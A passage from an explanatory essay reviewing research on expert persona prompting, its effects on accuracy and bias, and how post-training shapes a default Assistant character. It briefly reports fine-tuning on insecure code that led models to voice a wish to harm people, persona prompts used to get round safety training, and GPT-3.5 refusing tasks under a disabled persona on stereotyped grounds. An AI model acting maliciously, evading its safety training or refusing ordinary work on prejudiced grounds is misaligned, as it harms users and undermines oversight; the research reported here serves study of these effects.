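None of the twelve personas was a social scientist, so in that case Hu and colleagues used a description of a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" instead. They used the same description for the exam's miscellaneous subjects, where Llama's accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. Nearly two thirds of Llama's average loss came from the social science subjects, where the persona had no particular expertise.

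A method called PRISM uses personas selectively. It first has a model compare its own answers with and without a persona. It then trains a small add-on to reproduce the persona answers the model judged better, and a switch that decides whether to use the add-on for each new request. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM used the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions. MT-Bench scores rose slightly, from 7.56 to 7.76, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. PRISM avoided most of the harm from personas, but it did not raise MMLU accuracy above the no-persona level on any of the five models, so the results gave no sign that a persona could bring out additional factual knowledge.

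### Deeper answers that are harder to read

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question four times: with no role, with a short general instruction such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a detailed role chosen by each of two automatic methods. One method picked the role whose description was most similar to the question, and the other had a second model, Gemini Flash, choose from a shortlist.

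Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another developer, then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them. The average in the table covers all six.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Most similar role | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
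| Role chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the roles made answers deeper and less clear by similar amounts. Accuracy did not improve, although Claude rated it without comparing the answers to known ones. The detailed roles also produced longer answers, with more caveats and technical terms. Xiao and colleagues wrote those roles to encourage professional terminology, so the prompts themselves account for some of the lost clarity. The general instruction, which did not ask for such terminology, increased depth and reduced clarity by smaller amounts.

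Whether the trade was worthwhile depended on the type of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers given in a role chosen by a model scored 4.40, compared with 4.38 for answers given with no role. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the scores were 4.32 with the role and 4.44 without it. A patient may well benefit from a doctor's caution, but extra qualifications are of little use to someone trying to understand inflation.

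The experiment also tests methods for choosing a role in advance. Gemini Flash chose better than simple text similarity did, by a small but statistically significant margin. However, the average score with its chosen roles did not differ significantly from the average score with no role.

### What developers say about roles

Developers have promoted the technique despite mixed evidence. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* reports that model documentation in 2024 recommended giving the model an expert role and claimed that this improves accuracy and focuses the model more closely on what the task requires.

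The evidence that a role improves accuracy is weak. The claim that it improves focus is more plausible, because a role can indicate what kind of answer the user wants when the request doesn't. But in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the closest measure of focus was the relevance grade, which barely changed: 4.75 with no role, 4.73 with a general expert and 4.78 with a role chosen by a model. Their questions were already clear, so a role had little to add. A developer whose users write vague requests might see a larger benefit, but could perhaps get the same benefit by describing the desired answer directly.

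### Why the results disagree

The clearest division is between tests in which a model judges the answers and tests that check whether they are correct. While building PRISM, Hu and colleagues first had each model grade its own answers one at a time. Mistral rated the answers it gave as a mathematician above its ordinary ones in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when Qwen3-32B graded the same persona on MT-Bench, Mistral's mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was rewarding long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. They then showed the judge both answers together, in both orders, and counted a win only if the persona's answer won both times.

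GPT-4 was a much stronger judge than Mistral. Xu and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, but they did not correct for length, and their expert's answers were more than a quarter longer. GPT-4's preference for the expert's answers is therefore compatible with little or no gain in accuracy.

Kong and colleagues used questions with known answers, so judging cannot explain the gains they found. Their baseline explains many of those gains, because GPT-3.5 often did not write out its working when given a plain question. Qwen's default system prompt already calls it a helpful assistant, so Hu and colleagues' baseline for that model includes a mild persona. On Llama, deleting the default prompt lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.4 points, even with no expert persona added. Replacing a default prompt with an expert persona therefore combines the effect of removing the prompt with the effect of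 adding the persona.

Expert personas also range from five words to a full paragraph, and the long ones usually contain instructions as well as a description. Hu and colleagues' full mathematician persona describes someone who double-checks every operation and looks out for sign errors. That might help a model that writes out a solution, but a model that has to pick a letter immediately can't check anything. For the same reason, MMLU as they scored it is a poor test of the R1 models, which learned from long worked solutions.

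Kong and colleagues used the last-letters task to try to separate the effect of the role from that of prompt length. When the prompt included the teacher role but no reply from ChatGPT accepting it, accuracy was 60.8%. Adding generic replies of various lengths, which only offered to help, raised it to between 69.4% and 75.6%, and adding the reply they had selected raised it to 84.2%. They attribute the difference to stronger immersion in the role. But the selected reply also restates the task, which is to make new words by joining the last letters of several words. A similar reply without that reminder scored 74.2%, about the same as the generic ones. Repeating the task may have mattered more than immersion, as with Reynolds and McDonell's "masterful translator".

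Choosing a prompt after seeing the results adds a further bias. On AQuA, telling ChatGPT only that it was a maths teacher gave 57.1% accuracy, an improvement of 3.6 points, or about nine questions. Kong and colleagues then described the teacher as excellent and the user as a student (60.2%), added a reply in which ChatGPT accepts the role (61.4%), and extended that reply with an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics (63.8%). They compared these versions on the same 254 questions they used for the main result. Adding the invitation raised the score by six questions even though it doesn't mention skill, so part of the final score is probably luck. A fairer test would choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another.

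Finally, these experiments used weak models by current standards. The 2023 gains came mainly from GPT-3.5, while the largest losses in 2026 came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An unfamiliar prompt may hurt small models more. If so, Llama's sharp drop on social science would be weak evidence about larger models. Hu and colleagues expect the difference between task types to hold for larger models but did not test any.

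## Whether personas make reasoning less biased

Average accuracy can hide systematic bias. A model might answer correctly when a question's wording hints at the right answer and wrongly when it hints at another, and still do well on the test overall. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, worded to assume either the correct answer or an incorrect one. It found that a model can have strong average accuracy but almost no robustness to wording. Expert personas rarely improve accuracy, but they might still reduce bias if statisticians, doctors and philosophers are less biased than other people.

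### How biased human experts are

In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 84 research psychologists, many of them mathematically trained, to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result. They then asked how likely a repeat with 10 new people was to be significant on its own. The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate is about 48%, because a small sample often misses a real effect. These researchers knew the relevant statistics and still trusted small samples when they answered by intuition.

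Physicians are susceptible to framing, meaning that their choices can change depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In 1982, McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients die during the operation or soon after. Among all respondents, 18% chose radiation when the outcomes were given as survival rates, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were given as death rates. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

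Even professional philosophers, whose work is consistent argument, show order effects in their moral judgments, meaning that their verdict on one dilemma depends on which dilemma came before it. In two papers, published in 2012 and 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that these effects were about as large in philosophers as in other people. In the later paper, the effects persisted among philosophers who claimed expertise on those very dilemmas and among those who were asked to reflect before answering.

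In a study of political experts published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that qualifications and experience made little difference to the accuracy of their forecasts, and that how the experts thought mattered more. Those who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran forecasting tournaments and called the best performers superforecasters. These people tended to start from the base rate (how often events of that kind happen), then look for opposing reasons and revise their estimates in small steps. About an hour of training in such habits improved ordinary participants' accuracy by roughly 10%.

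A credential and a careful habit are therefore different cues. "You are a statistician" implies someone with a degree, who may be as easily misled by a small sample as Tversky and Kahneman's psychologists were. To reduce bias, a prompt would have to imply someone who calculates the chance of replication, or who restates a death rate as a survival rate before choosing. Some evidence from language models supports this. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that personas influence behaviour across tasks mainly when they are described in words that correspond to actions. The same research found that the story in which a task was set explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did.

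Surveys may not support this conclusion, because the experts mostly answered from intuition, whereas much of the expert writing in a model's training data is edited and reviewed. A statistician planning a real experiment, for example, would probably calculate the sample size. A prompt that implied a published analysis might therefore reduce bias even if one that implied a statistician did not, but the improvement would be due as much to the implied situation as to the implied person.

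### Rational personas and framing

The framing of a choice affects language models as well as people. In a problem from 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) gave GPT-3 many variants of this problem. GPT-3 chose the gamble 45% of the time when the options described lives saved and 74% of the time when they described deaths. In the original study, 28% of people chose the gamble when the options described lives saved and 78% when they described deaths.

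Newer models still show the effect. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on health, money, career and legal decisions. Each prompt gave either the chance of success, such as 60%, or the matching chance of failure, 40%. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The figure was 63.3% for GPT-4o mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Hardly any answers changed from "yes" to "no".

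These models have plenty of bias for a persona to remove, and *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) directly tests whether one does. Before each question, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which values each option by averaging over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Across twelve models, this reduced rational answers by 3.9% on questions about preferences, which ask what the model would choose. It had no significant effect on questions about beliefs, which ask what the model considers likely. The added sentence named a method as well as a kind of person, so this should have been a favourable test for personas. Perhaps the models made up an attitude to risk, since even a rational investor needs one and the sentence didn't specify it.

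Even personas that don't suggest careful reasoning can reduce framing effects. *Persona-Aware Evaluation of Cognitive Bias in LLMs* (2026) tested 162 personas that differed in gender, age, politics, income and education. On 100 financial tasks, these personas made framing reversals less common on average in ten instruction-tuned models. A stated age and income might give a model a stable reason for its choice, however the question is worded. If so, a statistician persona could reduce reversals in the same way, even if it didn't improve the model's statistical reasoning.

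The choice of measure also matters, because a model can show no framing effect and still respond to a persona or to the wording. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) studied gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. With no persona and no mention of a framing experiment, the model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings, so the measured framing effect was close to zero. A persona low in agreeableness lowered the share of sure choices to about half under both wordings, so the gap between them stayed small.

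*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found that wording can change the probabilities a model gives its options without changing its choices. In one scenario, a model called Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it gave the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. People usually shift the other way, becoming more willing to gamble when they face losses.

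### Anchoring in a rational decision-maker's answers

Anchoring is the pull of a prominent but irrelevant number or detail on a judgement. Tests of it show that a model's reasoning can look very different while its answers barely change. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 answer 363 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, each after reading another model's analysis. In one prompt they told it to follow Bayesian principles, which means revising probabilities in proportion to the evidence, and in another they told it to make decisions with typical human biases.

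A language model then labelled the biases in DeepSeek's responses and found anchoring in 94.0% of cases under the biased prompt and 1.6% under the rational one. Accuracy differed far less. With analyses written by GPT-5.1, the rational decision-maker answered 88.1% of questions correctly and the biased one 85.1%. With analyses by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 78.7% and 72.4%.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure how a model's wording might mislead people, not to improve DeepSeek, so they did not need a plain prompt. Without one, the whole difference could come from the biased prompt lowering performance. Since one prompt asked for biases, the labels mostly show that DeepSeek followed its instructions. Even when prompted to act as a rational decision-maker, DeepSeek seemed overconfident in 47.2% of cases.

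### Forecaster personas on real questions

Forecasting allows a better test, because outcomes show who was right and Tetlock's research describes what kind of author to imply. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. Topics included wars, elections, interest rates and the temperature at a French weather station.

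The researchers compared a control prompt, a plain request for a probability, with 37 modified versions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. In the table, a negative number means better forecasts than the control.

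| Change to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Ask for the base rate first | −0.011 |
| Superforecaster persona | −0.001 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Warning about anchoring | +0.001 |
| Warning about round numbers | +0.011 |
| Ask for Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Of these changes, only the request for Bayesian reasoning had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found significant gains from the base-rate and 100-cases prompts, but it did not account for the repeated use of the same questions and models, so it probably overstated the certainty of those gains.

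With the superforecaster persona, the models' forecasts were 17.1 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the control. The more extreme forecasts improved accuracy on some questions and reduced it about as much on others.

In a second study with the same questions, Schoenegger and colleagues added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried a longer superforecaster persona. The persona's effect was −0.002, again indistinguishable from zero. They also tried instructions that superforecasters had written for language models, which involved estimating the odds of the event under several related conditions. Those instructions made the forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023.

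These results rule out a large benefit, but the margin of error on each figure is about 0.011, so the persona could have improved the Brier score by around 5% undetected. The prompts also contained no recent news. Superforecasters gain part of their advantage by looking for information and updating their forecasts often, which a model that answers once from memory cannot do.

### Personas that introduce bias

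A persona can also make a model's reasoning more biased. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects from mathematics to law. They focused on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored 33% lower on average with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. When they asked the same model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no.

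Refusals made up 58% of the errors under the disabled persona. One refusal included the claim that a physically disabled person could not carry out legal research. The bias also affected questions that the model answered. On college mathematics questions that it attempted under both personas, it scored 39% lower as a supporter of Donald Trump than as a supporter of Barack Obama.

One of the three persona instructions asked for responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages a model to guess at the persona's limits. A looser instruction might have lowered scores less. But the model did as well with the persona "a human", introduced in the same words, as with no persona, so the loss came from what it associated with particular identities, not just from the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the study, was less affected, but 42% of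 the personas still lowered its score on at least one set of questions.

More recent work found that personas can lead models into a human-like bias called motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash et al., 2025) tested eight models with eight political and demographic personas. In one task, taken from research on people, the models interpreted a table of figures about gun control. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read the figures correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Personas also made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Both percentages are the largest effects observed, so typical effects were smaller.

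The persona may have caused the motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on what they call base LLMs, and the models did not behave as people had. The two papers used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is consistent with the author-mixture view, in which a cue for a partisan author brings out that partisan's way of judging evidence as well as their opinions.

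Personas with opposing leanings might correct one another. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model consider a question from the viewpoints of contrasting social identities, such as male and female, and from a neutral one, then revise its judgement over several rounds. This reduced social bias on two benchmarks more than existing prompting methods did, without harming the model's basic reasoning ability. Errors that differ between authors can cancel out, as with the chess models that played better than their teachers. But the method was designed for stereotypes about social groups, and there are no obvious opposing personas for an error such as anchoring, which nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

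### A persona that agrees with human judges

The largest reported effect of a persona on a model's judgements comes from a task with no objectively right answer. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used content checks from Netflix, in which human annotators had decided whether text met the company's guidelines. They had a leading commercial model make the same yes-or-no decisions while taking on each of 1,500 personas in turn. On one task about sensitive content, agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.416 with the worst persona to 0.792 with the best.

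Those scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". For each answer, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the annotators' labels that the model matched. A perfect score is 1. If annotators labelled 90% of the items "no", a model that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47. A score near 0.4 can therefore come from a persona that gives almost the same answer to everything.

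It is hard to tell whether the best persona improved on a plain prompt for judging sensitive content, because Netflix had two such tasks and Dong and colleagues do not specify which one they used. Without a persona or written reasoning, the model scored 0.901 on one and 0.622 on the other, so the best persona was either much worse or much better. The comparison is clearer for another task, judging whether a title from the catalogue answered a user's request. Most personas scored around 0.45, while the plain prompt scored 0.513 on what may have been a slightly different set of items. The best persona reached about 0.65, but picking the highest of 1,500 scores after seeing the results exaggerates what a user could expect. Dong and colleagues describe their persona results as preliminary.

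Even a reliable gain on this task would not show that a persona had made the model less biased, because the correct answers are the annotators' labels, which reflect any biases the annotators share. If the annotators tended to overlook insults aimed at one group, a persona that also overlooked them would score higher than a fairer one. Agreement with annotators is a sensible goal for a company that wants its own guidelines applied consistently, but testing for bias requires a standard that does not depend on the annotators' judgment, such as the rule that two descriptions of the same odds should lead to the same advice.

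### Naming the error or naming the person

A user who already knows which bias to avoid can name it in the prompt instead of using a persona, but this may not help. Schoenegger and colleagues tested both warnings and a persona on the same forecasting questions, and neither improved the forecasts. *CogBias* (2026) cites research showing that anchoring also persists in people who know about it in advance. Naming a bias could even strengthen it in a model trained on the psychology literature. The model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then it reproduced the experiment's famous result.

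Telling a model how to counter the bias seems to work better than only warning it. Zhang and colleagues told three models to work out the probabilities of both success and failure and to base their advice on the underlying odds. The share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. When the researchers put both probabilities in the prompt, the share fell to 6.7%. That is about as low as it could go, because the models gave different answers 7.1% of the time when given the same prompt twice.

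Writing out both probabilities also makes the two prompts nearly identical, so the agreement between the answers is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad. But the method removes the cause of the inconsistency, whereas an instruction relies on the model to correct for it.

The same approach works against base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when given specific evidence about a case. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Only about 9% of those who test positive are ill, but many people conclude that someone who tests positive is probably ill. Counting makes the right answer easier to see. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so 9 of the roughly 98 people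 who test positive are ill. *CogBias* cites evidence that stating the problem in counts reduces base-rate neglect in both people and language models. The most promising prompt in the forecasting study used the same idea by asking about 100 similar cases.

In one experiment, changing the persona's description reduced bias more than telling the model not to be biased. Gupta and colleagues tried to undo the harm from their demographic personas by telling GPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to rely on stereotypes, or to treat the persona as being as capable as any human. None of these instructions helped much, and the last made one of the gaps larger. Changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, or to a lawyer for legal ones, reduced the bias considerably. A general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well. The added profession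 offset harm caused by another part of the persona, so this result does not suggest that adding a historian to a plain prompt would reduce bias.

Personas are appealing mainly because they might prevent errors that nobody thought to mention in the prompt. Restating the odds helps only with framing, and asking for a base rate helps only when there is one to find, but a careful author would avoid both errors and many others. The superforecaster persona was a reasonable attempt to imply such an author, since the research behind it describes habits rather than credentials. However, it made the models' forecasts bolder without changing their accuracy.

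## How post-training fixes a default author

Expert personas have added little to the accuracy of instruction-tuned models, possibly because post-training had already given those models a careful default author. Marks and colleagues give a detailed account of how post-training could do this, which they call the persona selection model.

On this account, a language model learns many characters during pre-training, because predicting a novel, a speech or an argument on a forum involves predicting the people in it. Post-training then refines the knowledge, temperament and aims of one character, the Assistant, but the model still produces an answer by predicting what a character would write. For example, a base model could write good code but often didn't. When developers reward good code, the Assistant becomes a good programmer, and users get good code without asking the model to write as an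 expert.

After post-training, the model can still write as other authors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The model continued the request as if it were a line in the data file of a programming notebook, much as a base model might, rather than writing a poem. Post-training had made the Assistant the default author of replies in a dialogue, but apparently had much less effect on other kinds of text.

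### Training examples as evidence

In the strict version of this theory, fine-tuning is conditioning, and each training example moves weight towards the authors who would have written it. For a prompt x, an approved answer y and two groups of authors, the rule is

new odds of a careful author = old odds × p(y | careful author, x) / p(y | other author, x)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose careful authors start with a weight of 20% and are twice as likely as others to write each approved answer. Training on ten such answers raises their odds from 1:4 to 256:1, a weight of 99.6%. The 6-to-1 cue from the earlier example then adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the weight, compared with 40 before training.

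The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour broadly. As Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Someone who inserts security holes into code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the researchers reworded the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same code no longer had this effect. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

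In an online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that stayed well-meaning would also have seemed to confirm the theory. Someone replied that many of the security holes looked too blatant to be careless, and that the theory predicts only a more malicious model than before the training, not a mostly malicious one. The critic accepted that the result with the birds was harder to explain away.

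Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong. In one of their experiments, a user's message described two tasks, a dice problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a plan to poison a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The message said a coin flip would decide between them and broke off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads", which selected the dice problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The user was writing the message, so a better estimate of the Assistant's character should not have changed the prediction. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found some internal features only in post-trained models, though in one case these were less than 1% of all features.

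*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, so strict conditioning does not obviously predict this change. But the result fits the looser claim that a model represents the Assistant much as it represents the people described in its training text.

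Assistants will play a pirate when asked, which is also puzzling if post-training is strict conditioning, because one sentence in a prompt should hardly outweigh thousands of training examples. They probably do it because those examples show the Assistant following instructions. A persona prompt would then produce the Assistant playing a part, and an Assistant playing an expert may reason much as it would without the prompt.

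### Directions for character

Some of the evidence for a default author comes from inside models. At each step, a model's layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed how to find a direction in these numbers for a character trait, which they called a persona vector. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and compares responses that show the trait with responses that do not. Like Karvonen's skill direction for chess, the vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding or subtracting it while the model writes strengthens or weakens the trait.

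Chen and colleagues found directions inside language models for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts). According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning all move a model along these directions. If prompts and fine-tuning change the same internal quantity, it is reasonable to call both conditioning. *Story Imprinting* cites later research in which related directions appeared early in pre-training and still worked after post-training.

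The hallucination vector is the most relevant of these to reasoning quality. Weakening the trait should reduce a model's false claims, and it could improve calibration if the model also became less sure of its guesses. The benefit would be like that of the Professor Smith prompt, which worked largely by getting GPT-3 to decline to answer.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had three instruction-tuned models answer 240 questions under each prompt. Another model judged whether each answer fitted its role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that fitted to get a vector, then looked for the direction in which the role vectors differed most.

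In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to professionals such as analysts, reviewers and consultants. When the models were given no role, their activations lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation with no role minus the average over all the roles.

This map may explain why an expert persona changes so little and a low-skill persona can change more. The roles closest to the default included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer, while the fool was among the furthest away in two of the models. So asking an assistant to be a researcher or a lawyer probably moves it only a short distance. Lu and colleagues did not test whether distance along the axis predicts accuracy, so this explanation is a conjecture.

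They found that models usually took on nearby roles without ceasing to be the Assistant. When they told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The test questions were about identity, so they do not show whether the model debugged any better as Carter.

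To test whether post-training had created the axis, Lu and colleagues took the direction from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the Assistant end, the base models described more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful people the model had already learned to imitate. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion, which probes could detect in both base and instruction-tuned models.

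These are mainly differences of manner, and the one test of accuracy found little change. Lu and colleagues limited how far Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B could stray from the Assistant, using the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along that axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the rule raises it to τ; otherwise it leaves h unchanged. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get round the models' safety training. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady. Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings partly by these same scores, so the scores may slightly understate any loss of ability. They showed no substantial gain either, so holding a model closer to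 the Assistant made it safer but did not noticeably improve its reasoning.

Post-training can also change the default author's manner in ways unrelated to accuracy. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared successive versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that its advice became more reassuring after post-training. In a blinded study with 178 participants, experienced advice-givers still ranked the post-trained model above three models trained to imitate human advice.

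But post-training does not fix the default author completely. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that requests for coding help kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations, discussions about the nature of AI, and requests to write in a particular voice drew them away. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A cue can therefore still move an assistant a long way, but mostly away from the professionals an expert persona would name.

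### Does post-training elicit ability or teach it?

If post-training only selects an author, it should not enable a model to solve problems that were beyond the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards.

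The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every set of mathematics problems. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code and in problems with images, although in those tests they mostly started from instruction-tuned models.

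Training can raise one measure and lower the other, as in this invented example with two problems. The first two columns of numbers give the chance of success on a single attempt.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training makes a good method for problem A the default, but removes a rare method that sometimes solved problem B. In the author mixture, it puts more weight on authors who were usually right and removes some who occasionally succeeded where the others failed.

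A model could also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in solutions to the hardest problems. A base model had answered 25 of the hardest school problems correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. They also found that a base model gave high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current verifiable-reward training makes existing reasoning more likely but does not add fundamentally new kinds of reasoning.

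The experiment shows only a limited amount about prompting, because the base models received no worked examples and often wrote badly formatted answers. Some of the gain on a single attempt may have come from learning the format, and a better prompt might have closed part of that gap. A model that succeeds 1 time in 100 is of little use to someone who cannot check its answers, so training that raises the rate to 9 in 10 makes a great practical difference, even if it teaches the model nothing new.

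Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods of the time and leave open whether much longer training would go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. This could plausibly help because a model that fails every attempt at a problem earns no reward and learns nothing from it, but practice on easier problems may help it solve the hard one.

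Other kinds of post-training can teach a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model, however many attempts each had. Donoway and colleagues also found in 2025 that small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. This is consistent with the results in mathematics, because pre-training text contains a great deal of worked mathematics but may have taught a small model almost nothing about solving chess puzzles. How much post-training teaches probably depends on how much of the task the model already knew.

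### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Accuracy alone cannot separate elicitation from teaching, because a model with a hidden ability and a model with none can start and finish with the same scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model takes in along the way. Before training on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer is to the model, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, in bits. They subtract the finished model's average surprise on new examples and add up the differences:

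EDL = Σᵢ [surprise at example i − average surprise after training]

Suppose two models start with 1 bit of surprise per answer, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely options, and finish with 0.1. The first already has the ability and needs only five examples to recognise the task. Its surprise on each is 0.9 bits above the final 0.1, for a total of 4.5 bits. The second learns the ability steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.45 bits, for a total of 450 bits. These numbers are invented, but *Bits That Count* reports that in real models, elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example was sometimes enough to elicit much of a model's ability.

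*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from training all of them. If so small a change can draw out an ability, a sentence in a prompt might too. But ordinary post-training changes far more than a hundred parameters and trains on far more than one example, so it has probably already drawn out most of what a short description of an expert could.

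### What this means for an expert prompt

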